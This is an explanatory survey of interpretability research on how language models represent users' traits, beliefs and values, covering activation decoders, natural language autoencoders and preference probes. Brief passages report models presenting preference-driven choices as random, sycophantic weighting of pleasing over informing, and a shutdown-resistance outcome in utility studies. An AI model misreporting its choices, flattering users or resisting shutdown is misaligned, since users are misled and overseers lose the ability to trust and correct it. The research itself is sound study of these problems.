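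This second model, the decoder, usually starts as a copy of the chat model. Suppose Ruth asks for a weekend plan. The chat model processes her message, and the software saves the activations. The decoder receives a row of question marks, one for each token whose activations were saved, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's job is?" The software inserts the saved activations at the question marks, so the decoder has to answer from them without access to Ruth's words. Training adjusts the decoder until its answers match known ones.

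The known answers are hard to obtain, because nobody can look up what a model believes about a user.

### How researchers elicit revealed beliefs

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce took the answers from the chat model's behaviour. They gave the model follow-up questions that didn't name a trait but whose answers depended on it. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driver's licence and the model suggests an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Tokyo, even if they actually live in Leeds. Belief Self-Distillation instead uses direct questions about the trait and forces the model to pick an option.

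The researchers sampled several replies to each follow-up question and used a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, to turn them into numbers. This model judged which value of the trait each reply assumed, with "none of the above" as an option. It judged each reply up to ten times with the options in different orders, and the researchers averaged its probabilities.

They used this procedure to build a training set covering 80 attributes, each with between 3 and 20 possible values. Every example combines a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) with a question from the user. In one example, the system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The researchers kept an example only if it passed two tests:

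- The value in the system prompt had the highest probability in the revealed belief.
- That probability was more than 0.01 higher than with an empty system prompt.

The second test exists because models have default assumptions, such as that the user lives in the United States. Without the test, an example could pass even if the system prompt had made no difference.

For Llama-3.1-8B, 78,964 of about 399,000 candidate examples passed, and for the 70-billion-parameter version, 109,514 of about 422,000 did. Some of the rejected examples were probably badly written, but the models also often gave replies that didn't clearly reflect what they had just been told about the user. Labelling activations with the user's stated traits would therefore have mislabelled many of the activations.

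Two stronger models then checked the remaining examples and wrote questions and answers for the decoder. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, because the system prompt contains the answer.

### Reading real conversations

The researchers left six attributes, including gender, age group and marital status, out of the training set and tested whether the decoder could still read them. On most test sets, the decoder did at least as well as asking the chat model an open question such as "What gender do you think I am?" It did worse on a set of invented self-descriptions that hinted at the user's country, occupation or religion.

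Real conversations from PRISM were harder, because the hints are subtle and the follow-up request can itself create the model's belief about the user. For example, when asked to write a story about the user, Llama-3.1-8B almost always made the main character a woman. The researchers found only two requests that worked, one for an imaginary Wikipedia biography box and one for an imaginary obituary, and these worked only for gender and only in the smaller model. They kept the conversations in which both requests gave the same gender.

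The decoder matched the user's actual gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the model's own answers when asked. It matched the model's revealed belief more often, 73 per cent of the time, as a decoder of beliefs should. It also matched that belief better than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders.

These scores are modest, since random guesses about gender would be right about half the time. Choi and colleagues also didn't compare the decoder with a classifier that sees only the wording of the conversation, the baseline that Garg recommends. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the decoder matched users' actual gender only 47 per cent of the time. Asking the model directly gave a match 26 per cent of the time with an open question and 6 per cent with multiple choice. Guessing would score higher than 6 per cent, so the model was presumably avoiding the answers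 "male" and "female". As developers train models to be more careful about such topics, asking them may become a poor way to find out what they infer about users.

### Why steering needed every layer

Researchers can also use a decoder to change a model's belief about its user. To make the model treat a Swiss user as Lebanese, Choi and colleagues wrote ten questions whose correct answers would involve Lebanon if the user were Lebanese. They adjusted the activations in 20 small steps, each making the decoder more likely to give those answers. Then they put the adjusted activations back into the chat model and measured its revealed belief again.

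The result depended on which activations the decoder read. One version in the table uses keys and values, the numbers that attention heads compute at each layer to pass information between tokens.

| What the decoder reads | Reading beliefs | Steering the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of one middle layer | Works | Mostly fails |
| Activations of every layer | Works about equally well | Works for most of the changes tried |
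| Keys and values of every layer | Works about equally well | Mostly fails |

The decoder needs to find a belief in only one place to read it, but an edit has to reach every place the reply depends on to change the model's behaviour. By the middle layer, attention heads in earlier layers have already passed hints from Ruth's message to later tokens, and editing the middle layer doesn't change those hints. This probably explains part of the result, but not all of it, because the decoder that reads keys and values covers every layer and still fails.

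The search may also be finding changes that affect only the decoder. Another experiment supports this. The researchers found small groups of neurons, between 8 and 26 per country, that influence whether Llama-3.1-8B treats a user as being from France, India or South Korea. Turning these neurons up changed the chat model's behaviour and the answers of both the one-layer and the all-layer decoder. The one-layer decoder can therefore follow a real change in the model's belief. But a search that is free to alter the activations in any way often gets the desired answer from this decoder without changing what the chat model uses.

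A dashboard built on the one-layer decoder could therefore show Ruth's correction as accepted while the assistant behaved as before. To avoid this, developers would have to check the assistant's replies as well as the decoder's new reading.

### Answers without evidence

A decoder answers every question it gets, including questions about things the activations don't contain. A decoder trained on a broad mix of questions about activations is commonly called an activation oracle. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the answers are plain sentences with no sign of certainty, and studies whether agreement among answers can serve as a probability. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) explored a similar idea in *Building Better Activation Oracles*.

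*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports the opposite error, in which a fine-tuned decoder fails to put into words a concept that is present in the activations.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) makes the answers easier to check by letting a reader see which concepts an answer could have drawn on. An encoder first reduces the activations to a short list of active concepts, and the decoder has to answer from that list. The system, trained partly on Transluce's data, recovered user attributes accurately and did better on the paper's tests than an ordinary decoder.

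Someone still has to ask the decoder a question. A person who asks whether the model thinks Ruth is caring for a parent has already guessed the important part, and the question gives the decoder a hint.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that needs no questions. The method trains two copies of the model being studied. The verbaliser receives one activation vector, h, and writes a few short paragraphs, z, about it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which resembles a sparse autoencoder with English in place of the list of features.

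Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt vector and all vectors have length 1. The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.08. If the squared error averages 0.08 across all activations, and their squared distance from the mean averages 0.32, the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75. The FVE would be 0 if the reconstructor always returned the mean, and 1 if it reconstructed every activation perfectly.

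An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore start by having Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. They train the verbaliser to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation and learns to favour those that lead to a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns from the same explanations. A penalty for straying too far from the verbaliser's starting point helps keep the explanations readable. The finished NLAs reach an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

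The researchers tested the explanations on cases where they could tell what information the activations ought to contain, including user traits that can be inferred from the context, such as gender or occupation. The explanations became more informative during training in all three Claude models studied, though some improvements were small. They add that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on all of these tasks. The scores are useful for comparing NLAs, but they don't show that an NLA finds anything about a user that an attentive reader of the conversation would miss.

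### The user who was "really" Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes mistakenly answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that touched on self-harm, a user writing in English mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian.

The researchers found references to Russian in the explanations of tokens before the word "vodka". These explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian, so the mention of vodka probably did not cause it to use that language.

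They then counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five conversations that ended with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each conversation, the explanations mentioned the reply's language long before the reply began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

Since the references came before any plausible clue, the researchers suspected the training data. If it contained prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language, the model would have learned to search English text for signs of the writer's "real" language. They searched the data and found such examples.

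An investigator with a fixed list of probes would have needed one for native language and a reason to look at it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't imagine what question they could have asked a decoder to arrive at the same observation.

The count of language names leaves some doubt about whether the model represented the user as Russian or only selected the language of its reply early. The faulty training data could have produced either. Editing the explanation could help distinguish them. In another experiment, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation, converted both versions back into vectors, and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme at the end of the model's couplet about half the time. Researchers could similarly replace "native Russian speaker" with "native English speaker", leave the explanation's text about the reply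 unchanged, and check which language the model uses.

### Invented details

NLA explanations contain many false statements. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example of an explanation that quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the original text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the theme of a text were right more often than statements about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA got the general subject right but named a chronicle that the passage hadn't mentioned. Statements that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the explanations and confirm important findings by other methods.

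For Ruth, this could mean an explanation that is right that a relative is ill but wrong about which one. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the conversation. If the explanation also includes a claim that she feels guilty about her training, the conversation may contain nothing to check it against.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They split each explanation into claims and had a language model check them against the source text. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. The explanations were still informative, because another language model, given only an explanation, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

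However, that measure is too harsh for inferences about users, because it counts a claim as unsupported unless the text states or implies it. If a model wrongly takes an English speaker for a Russian, an explanation that accurately reports this belief will be counted as unsupported. The high rate means that readers can't trust the details explanations give about the conversation, but it doesn't measure how often explanations are wrong about what the model has inferred.

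Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that training only requires an explanation to identify its activation, and a false description can do that. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "sister" whenever a user's father was ill, and the reconstructor learned to treat "sister" as meaning the father. The reconstruction would be excellent even though the explanation was false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar decoder whose texts identified the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7 per cent of cases, though linear probes were still better at classifying those activations.

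### Attempts to reduce confabulation

The simplest remedy is to reward true statements. A forum post, *Anthropic’s NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated… until I fixed the reward*, describes an NLA for the open model Qwen 3.6-27B. About 90 per cent of the specific claims in its explanations had no support in the text. Replacing the names and numbers in the explanations with others of the same kind reduced the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style reduced it by only 0.072, so the reconstructor was relying heavily on details that were mostly false.

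The post's author added a reward for names and numbers in the verbaliser's output that also appear in the source text. The share of names and numbers that matched the source rose from 12 to 42 per cent, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. But the reward counts only exact matches, so it encourages the verbaliser to repeat what Ruth typed and does nothing to improve the accuracy of statements about what the model inferred from her words.

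In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to judge the claims. They rewarded specific true claims and penalised false ones, while claims that nobody could check, such as those about the model's inner state, didn't affect the reward. When they applied this reward throughout training, the verbaliser learned to be vague. For a text about a university's Korean language programme, one explanation became little more than an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Applying the reward only for a short final phase made the claims more accurate without much loss of detail. But this training can't directly improve statements about a user's unspoken motives, because they don't affect the reward.

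Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" is informative because it rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess stays the same and the explanation earns no extra reward. Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to choose right, and the verbaliser gets credit for it. In three open models, this kept most of the gain in useful information while slowing the growth of unsupported claims. The researchers acknowledge that the new objective can still reward unsupported wording.

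*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses two stages. In the first, a model turns the activation into a general text that isn't tailored to any particular question. The second stage evaluates that text.

### The cost of reading a whole conversation

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

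To reduce computation, Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over a window of tokens and explained the average. This worked well for information present throughout the window, such as a model's representation of a result as made up, but badly for a secret word that showed up mainly at a single token. If Ruth mentions her father once in a long conversation about running shoes, an explanation of a wide window could easily omit him.

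### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, is much cheaper to apply. It shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how the researchers measured the way small changes at one layer affect the final layer, and averaged this over many positions and a thousand texts. The result is one matrix J per layer. Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the matrix W that the model itself uses to score possible next words, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

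scores = W · J · h (with a rescaling step before W).

Suppose the rows of W · J are (1, 0, −1) for "hospital", (1, −1, 0) for "brief" and (0, 1, 1) for "running". If we ignore the rescaling, Ruth's earlier vector, (2, 1, −1), gives these words scores of 3, 1 and 0, so "hospital" comes first.

The lens can reveal words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. When Claude completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

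Nobody seems to have used the lens to read a model's inferences about its user. The original paper's closest result is that signs of the assistant's own reactions, such as empathy, appear while the model is still reading the user's message. Other researchers have applied the lens to different questions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) looks for signs that a model treats a statement in its prompt as false, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) studies the assistant's character.

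Anyone who tries the lens on users will face two limitations. The basic version only covers single-token concepts, which excludes "caring for a parent", although *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes an extension for longer phrases. A word can also appear in the lens without driving the behaviour being studied. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language Claude named, but Claude still continued the passage in Spanish.

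### What free text adds for goals and values

A sentence can express more than a label. "Wants to finish the marathon, but would drop it if her father needed her" includes a goal, a value and their order of priority. Ruth would find this far more useful than a score for "family-oriented", because she could see exactly what to correct.

Researchers have not yet shown that decoders can produce such sentences reliably. Transluce's reading tests covered gender, age, country, occupation, religion and similar facts. Researchers tested NLAs on traits such as gender and occupation. Religion is related to values, but none of these tests covered what a person is trying to achieve or what matters most to them.

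When a decoder describes a user's values, it is also harder to tell whether it read them from the chat model's activations or guessed them. A decoder is a language model, and it has learned that most people would put a dying parent before a race. If it detects only "father", "hospital" and "marathon", it can write a plausible sentence about Ruth's priorities that the chat model never represented. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), researchers addressed a similar problem by training a model on facts about invented people. In one version, they shuffled the facts so that a person's name gave no clue to them, and a decoder could answer correctly only by reading the activations. An equivalent test for values would include users with unusual priorities, such as someone who has made peace with missing visiting hours because their father wants them to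 race. If the decoder still said that this user put their father first, it would be repeating a stereotype instead of reading the activations.

Bazzani and Mossing found some evidence that a model's activations can reveal more than the model will state when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B texts by writers of different ages, native languages and historical periods, after removing any that gave the answer away. The model usually identified these traits better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the texts. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the texts alone, so the advantage may shrink as models improve.

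To check a statement about Ruth's values, researchers would need to test whether it predicts what the model does. If the explanation is that the model represents Ruth as putting her father before the marathon, the model should move a long run that clashes with visiting hours, even if nobody mentions priorities. If the researchers delete the message about the hospital, both the explanation and the plan should change. They could also reverse the priority in the explanation and steer the model with the vector difference between the two versions. This should change the plan more often than steering with a random vector of the same size.

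It would help to test decoders on a model whose belief about its user is known. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses a model trained to assume a user's gender without ever revealing it. Researchers could train another model to assume that a user puts family before sport, and see whether a decoder finds that assumption without a leading question.

Any such check needs a comparison with someone who has only the conversation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) judges explanations of a model's behaviour by whether they help predict its response to an edited prompt. According to Bazzani and Mossing, several methods that read activations, including NLAs, did not improve these predictions over the transcript alone. On that evidence, someone could predict just as well from the conversation how an assistant's advice to Ruth would change if her father recovered.

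## Telling the user's values apart from the model's own preferences

Suppose Ruth asks an assistant to choose between two marathon plans, a cautious one with plenty of rest and an ambitious one with more long runs. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations that predicts when it will recommend the cautious plan. If Ruth is cautious, the direction could reflect her actual caution, the model's belief that she is cautious, or the model's own preference for cautious plans.

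A model's own preferences can affect answers that should depend only on the user. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, they asked the models to pick at random between two activities as a tiebreaker for a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick activities that matched their stated preferences, and mostly presented these picks as random. If Ruth asks an assistant to pick at random between a swim and a long run, the choice may reflect the model's preferences, and a system that learned from what she did next would treat those preferences as hers.

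### A direction for the model's own choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a model's own preferences in its activations. They showed a model two tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and let it choose one to do. From many such choices among 6,000 tasks, they calculated each task's utility, a number that is higher the more readily the model chooses that task. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the end of the message containing the task.

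| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and measured utility, new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| The same, for topics left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Change in the probability of choosing a task when steered towards it instead of away | 0.94 | 0.06 |

A probe trained on embeddings of the task's text did worse in both models, so the topic alone doesn't explain these correlations. Changing the model's preferences while keeping the task the same provides better evidence. When the researchers added "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to the prompt, changes in the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. They also gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about its interests. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma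 and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

To steer a choice, the researchers added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. On Gemma, this moved the probability of choosing a task from about 0.01 to 0.99 at the strongest settings, while a random direction had no effect. Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. On Qwen, steering hardly worked, though they tried only ten pairs of tasks. The probe was slightly more accurate on Qwen than on Gemma, so accuracy was again a poor guide to how well a probe could steer choices.

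Removing the direction from Gemma left 98 to 99 per cent of its choices unchanged. So although Gemma's choices respond strongly to this direction, they don't depend on it, probably because the model also holds the relevant information in other directions.

### Preferences belong to the persona

Chat models play a helpful assistant by default, but a prompt can make them play another character, or persona, such as a mathematician, a slacker or a villain. Each persona prefers different tasks. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the default assistant's choices and applied it to Gemma's activations under six other personas.

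The evil persona is the most informative case, because its utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. The probe's predictions correlated at +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities, whereas a probe that could only detect what the assistant likes should have produced a negative correlation. The probe's preference between harmful and harmless replies also reversed with the persona, with harmless replies scoring 4.52 higher under the default assistant and harmful ones scoring 1.15 higher under the evil persona.

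Steering with the assistant's direction also worked for the other personas, moving the probability of choosing a task from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average. In open-ended conversations, steering made the evil persona more evil, but the default assistant's evil rating stayed at the bottom of the scale. The direction seems to encode something like "good according to the character speaking". If Ruth's running app gives its assistant the persona of a tough coach, the assistant's preferences may differ from those of the same model in another app.

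The personas only partly share this representation. A correlation of 0.24 is low, and each probe's predictions were skewed towards the persona it was trained on. When the researchers trained a sadistic persona into Qwen's weights rather than prompting for it, probes hardly transferred between it and the default assistant, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. But on a smaller Llama model, the assistant's probe did transfer to eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, on the ICML website, called the representation "largely shared across personas". The revised paper says that some preference information transfers, which fits the results better.

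### A "value axis" that tracks expected success

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, use "value" as researchers in reinforcement learning do, for how likely the current course of action is to achieve the goal. They wrote conversations in which an assistant edits paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies only +1 or −1. Once the assistant has discovered the rule, its next paragraph contains a point at which it satisfies the rule. The value axis is

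v = average activations after that point − average activations before it,

averaged over 300 conversations.

In Qwen3-8B, the reading along this axis was higher when the model treated its answer to a maths problem as correct, and it dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Steering upwards made the model less likely to change its approach and made it write fewer comments in its code, while steering downwards had the opposite effects.

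The axis measures progress towards a goal but doesn't show whether the goal matters to anyone. If the model is confidently writing Ruth an ambitious training plan, the reading could be high even though the plan leaves no time for her father.

It doesn't measure how much the model likes an option either. Training models to prefer a particular word did raise how often that word had the highest reading among the options, from 21 to 36 per cent of trials. But increasing an option's reading in the user's message didn't make the model choose it more often. By contrast, Gilg and colleagues' direction had a large effect when they added it to the tokens of a task.

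### Utilities from choices alone

Researchers can also estimate a model's preferences without access to its activations. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), whose method Gilg and colleagues adapted, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or stopping an attempt to shut the model down, and asked which they preferred. They asked each question 20 times, half with the options in reverse order. The utility of an outcome x is a bell curve with mean μₓ and variance σₓ², and the model prefers x to y with probability

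Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose "a runner follows a cautious plan" has a mean of 0.9, "a runner follows an ambitious plan" has a mean of 0.3, and both have a variance of 0.18. The fraction is 0.6/0.6 = 1, so the model prefers the cautious plan 84 per cent of the time.

The model's answer to a question that mentions no user is a baseline for its own preferences. If it chooses the cautious plan 84 per cent of the time with no user and 86 per cent of the time for a user named Ruth, the information about her has made little difference.

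One objection to such utilities is that a model's answers may be random or merely repeat its training data. Mazeika and colleagues tested for randomness by fitting utilities to random answers. These utilities predicted new choices 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with 92.0 per cent for those fitted to GPT-4o's answers. Larger models were also more consistent, and the largest almost never preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. The preferences may still come from training data, which the researchers suspect is why larger models have more similar utilities, but they argue that a consistent ranking can guide behaviour wherever it came from.

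The ranking also depends on the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make the same kinds of choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes mostly stayed the same, but exchange rates, meaning how many units of one good a model would trade for one unit of another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. A rate of 10 to 1 in one context could be about 25 to 1 or 4 to 1 in another. A developer could reasonably rely on the broad order, but not on a precise trade-off measured in a single context.

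Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, question whether these preferences affect behaviour. They told seven models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's essay, translation or other writing won a competition. Judges who didn't know the outcome chose work done for one the model ranked highly 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect differences in quality, since work written after an appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons against work from the ordinary prompt. Work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no cause attached.

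This is good evidence that a high utility doesn't work as a reward for these models. It is weaker evidence that the preferences have no effect, since someone can prefer one charity to another and write equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier research in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals. In *Value Leakage*, the models' preferences also affected picks that were supposed to be random. The assistant's preference for caution may therefore matter more when it recommends a plan than when it writes one.

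### Weighing informing against pleasing

If Ruth shows the assistant a bad training plan of her own and it calls the plan good, it may have inferred that she wants encouragement, or it may try to please everybody. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measure this kind of trade-off with a model of polite speech that psychologists developed for people. In each scenario, someone has made a cake, say, and asks for an opinion. The language model learns how many stars out of five the speaker would give it and chooses among eight remarks. The speaker's utility for a remark u is

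U(u) = ω_inf · U_inf(u) + ω_soc · U_soc(u) + ω_pre · U_pre(u).

U_inf is the log of the probability that the listener infers the true rating. U_soc is the rating the listener will expect, so it is higher for kinder remarks. U_pre measures how well the remark makes the speaker seem to strike an intended balance between honesty and kindness. That balance, φ, runs from 0 for kindness alone to 1 for information alone. The speaker chooses a remark with probability proportional to exp(αU), where a higher α means a more consistent speaker.

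Suppose Ruth's plan deserves one star, the third term is zero and α is 2. For "bad", U_inf is −0.5 and U_soc is 1.5. For "good", they are −3 and 4. With weights of 0.7 on informing and 0.3 on pleasing, "bad" has a utility of 0.1 and "good" has −0.9, so the speaker chooses "bad" over "good" 88 per cent of the time. Swapping the weights lowers that to 12 per cent. Researchers work backwards from the remarks a language model chooses to find the weights that best explain them.

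Murthy and colleagues found that instructions to be informative or kind changed the weights in the expected directions, and more strongly than they do in people. When told to make someone feel good, the models gave high weight to appearing kind but low weight to informing or actually pleasing the listener. The researchers suggest that this pattern is a sign of sycophancy. In open models, most of the change happened in the first quarter of preference training, and the choice of base model had a lasting effect.

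These weights describe the choices but don't show what caused them. In some versions of the task, the model had to predict what another person would say, so the weights could partly reflect its beliefs about people. The scenarios are also narrow, and the three goals may not be the ones that best describe a language model. To find out whether the assistant is adapting to Ruth, researchers could fit the weights separately for users who ask for blunt feedback and users who ask for encouragement. Similar weights for both groups would point to a habit of the model.

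### Readings that change during a conversation

Even a correct reading may not stay correct, because directions can flip during a conversation, as *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* showed. The researchers fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They included examples in which the user had declared "opposite day" and expected wrong answers, so that the direction would track truth rather than just the answer the model was supposed to give.

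The direction still reversed when the model played a role, such as a spiritual guide who ends up claiming to be a god. Its readings changed on questions about the role but mostly stayed the same on basic science questions. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. They changed much less after science-fiction stories, so the role seems to matter more than the topic. Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

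Suppose a system saves a reading of 0.8 for Ruth's caution while the assistant is playing a tough coach. That number may partly describe the coach. The study tested truth and, in a simpler experiment, ethics, so we don't yet know whether directions for a user's values reverse in the same way. Until someone tests this, it seems safer to save what Ruth said, such as "I'd rather miss the race than get injured", and have the model process it again in each conversation. A developer who does want to save a reading should at least check that it agrees across several conversations in which the assistant plays different roles.

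### A two-by-two test

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published experiment to what Ruth's case requires. They steered an assistant towards one of two opposing values while a simulated user pushed for the same value or the other one. Without steering, the three models they tested favoured self-direction over security, and concern for others over power. When the assistant and the user pushed for opposing values, the side that matched the model's default usually prevailed. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) similarly found that models are harder to steer towards priorities, such as self-enhancement, that conflict with their prosocial defaults. A system may therefore have accurate information about Ruth's values and still serve her less well if the model's defaults conflict with them.

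Liscio and colleagues measured values with a linear probe and assumed that it measured the assistant's alignment. Researchers could test whose value a direction encodes by writing four versions of a prompt. In the user's message, Ruth says either that she would rather miss the race than get injured, or that she would rather risk an injury than miss the race. The system prompt gives the assistant a persona that loves either careful preparation or bold attempts, but contains no instruction about what to recommend. All four versions end with the same description of the two plans, and the researchers read the direction at the last token of that description.

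Let u be +1 if Ruth is cautious and −1 if she is bold, and let p be the same for the persona. The four scores then determine the numbers in

score = m + a·u + b·p + c·u·p.

Here, a is the effect of Ruth's stated value, b is the effect of the persona, and c shows whether the effect of one depends on the other. The scores below are invented to show the pattern each hypothesis predicts.

| What the direction encodes | Both cautious | Ruth cautious, persona bold | Ruth bold, persona cautious | Both bold | a, b, c |
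|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's belief about Ruth | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| The persona's own taste | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| The coming recommendation, if it weighs both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Whether Ruth and the persona agree | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

A direction that only detects cautious language would produce the same scores as one that represents the recommendation the model is about to make. To rule this out, the researchers could add a version in which Ruth quotes her sister's cautious views and says nothing about her own. They should also repeat the test with many different wordings and later in the conversation, in case the direction no longer represents the same thing.

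A simpler version could adapt the prompts in which Gilg and colleagues told the model "you adore cheese". On Gemma, this sentence was in the user's message, so changing it to "I adore cheese" would assign the taste to the user with almost no change in wording. If the probe's scores rose just as much, the direction would not be specific to the model's own preferences.

Steering would then test whether the model uses the direction. The researchers could ask the model which plan Ruth would choose and which plan the assistant prefers. If the direction represents the model's belief about Ruth, steering along it should change the first answer but not the second. If neither answer changes, the result is inconclusive, as the failure to steer Qwen shows.

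None of this distinguishes Ruth's real caution from the model's belief about it, because the test changes only what she says. To separate the two, researchers would need real runners to choose their own plans and a model to predict each choice from the runner's messages. They could then examine the cases where the model predicts incorrectly. A direction that matches the model's prediction in these cases encodes its belief, while one that matches the runner's actual choice contains information about the runner that the model's answer doesn't reveal.

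## How assistants store and use memories of a person

Deployed assistants keep what they learn about a person as written statements. If Ruth says she would rather miss the race than get injured, the software can save that sentence and give it to the model months later. Each of the several steps in between can go wrong.

### From a conversation to a prompt

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a conversation and writes short statements about the user. If Ruth asks for a training plan that leaves Sundays free for the hospital, it might write "training for a spring marathon" and "visits her father on Sundays".
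2. **Save, merge or delete.** The software compares the new statements with the existing entries. It adds what is new, rewrites what has changed and removes what no longer holds.
3. **Retrieve.** When Ruth sends her next message, the software picks the entries that seem relevant. The simplest designs skip this step and use all of them.
4. **Place in the prompt.** The software puts the chosen entries in front of her message, and the model writes its reply.

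*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a test of all these steps, gives each memory entry an identifier, a category, the user's own words, a confidence level and a label for whether the user stated the preference or only implied it. Keeping the user's words makes it easier to check the extraction. But no field records when a preference applies or how much it matters, so the entries don't show that "my father comes first" matters more than "keep it short".

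Systems differ most in the second step. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) compares several. Mem0 breaks conversations into single facts and saves them in a searchable database and a graph of connections. Zep/Graphiti records both when something happened and when the system recorded it, which should help when plans change. A-MEM rewrites older notes as new information arrives. Letta lets the model choose what to keep in a small section that is always in the prompt and what to move to an archive.

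Retrieval usually relies on embeddings. The software ranks the entries by the cosine similarity between each entry's embedding and the query's:

cos(q, m) = q · m / (‖q‖ ‖m‖).

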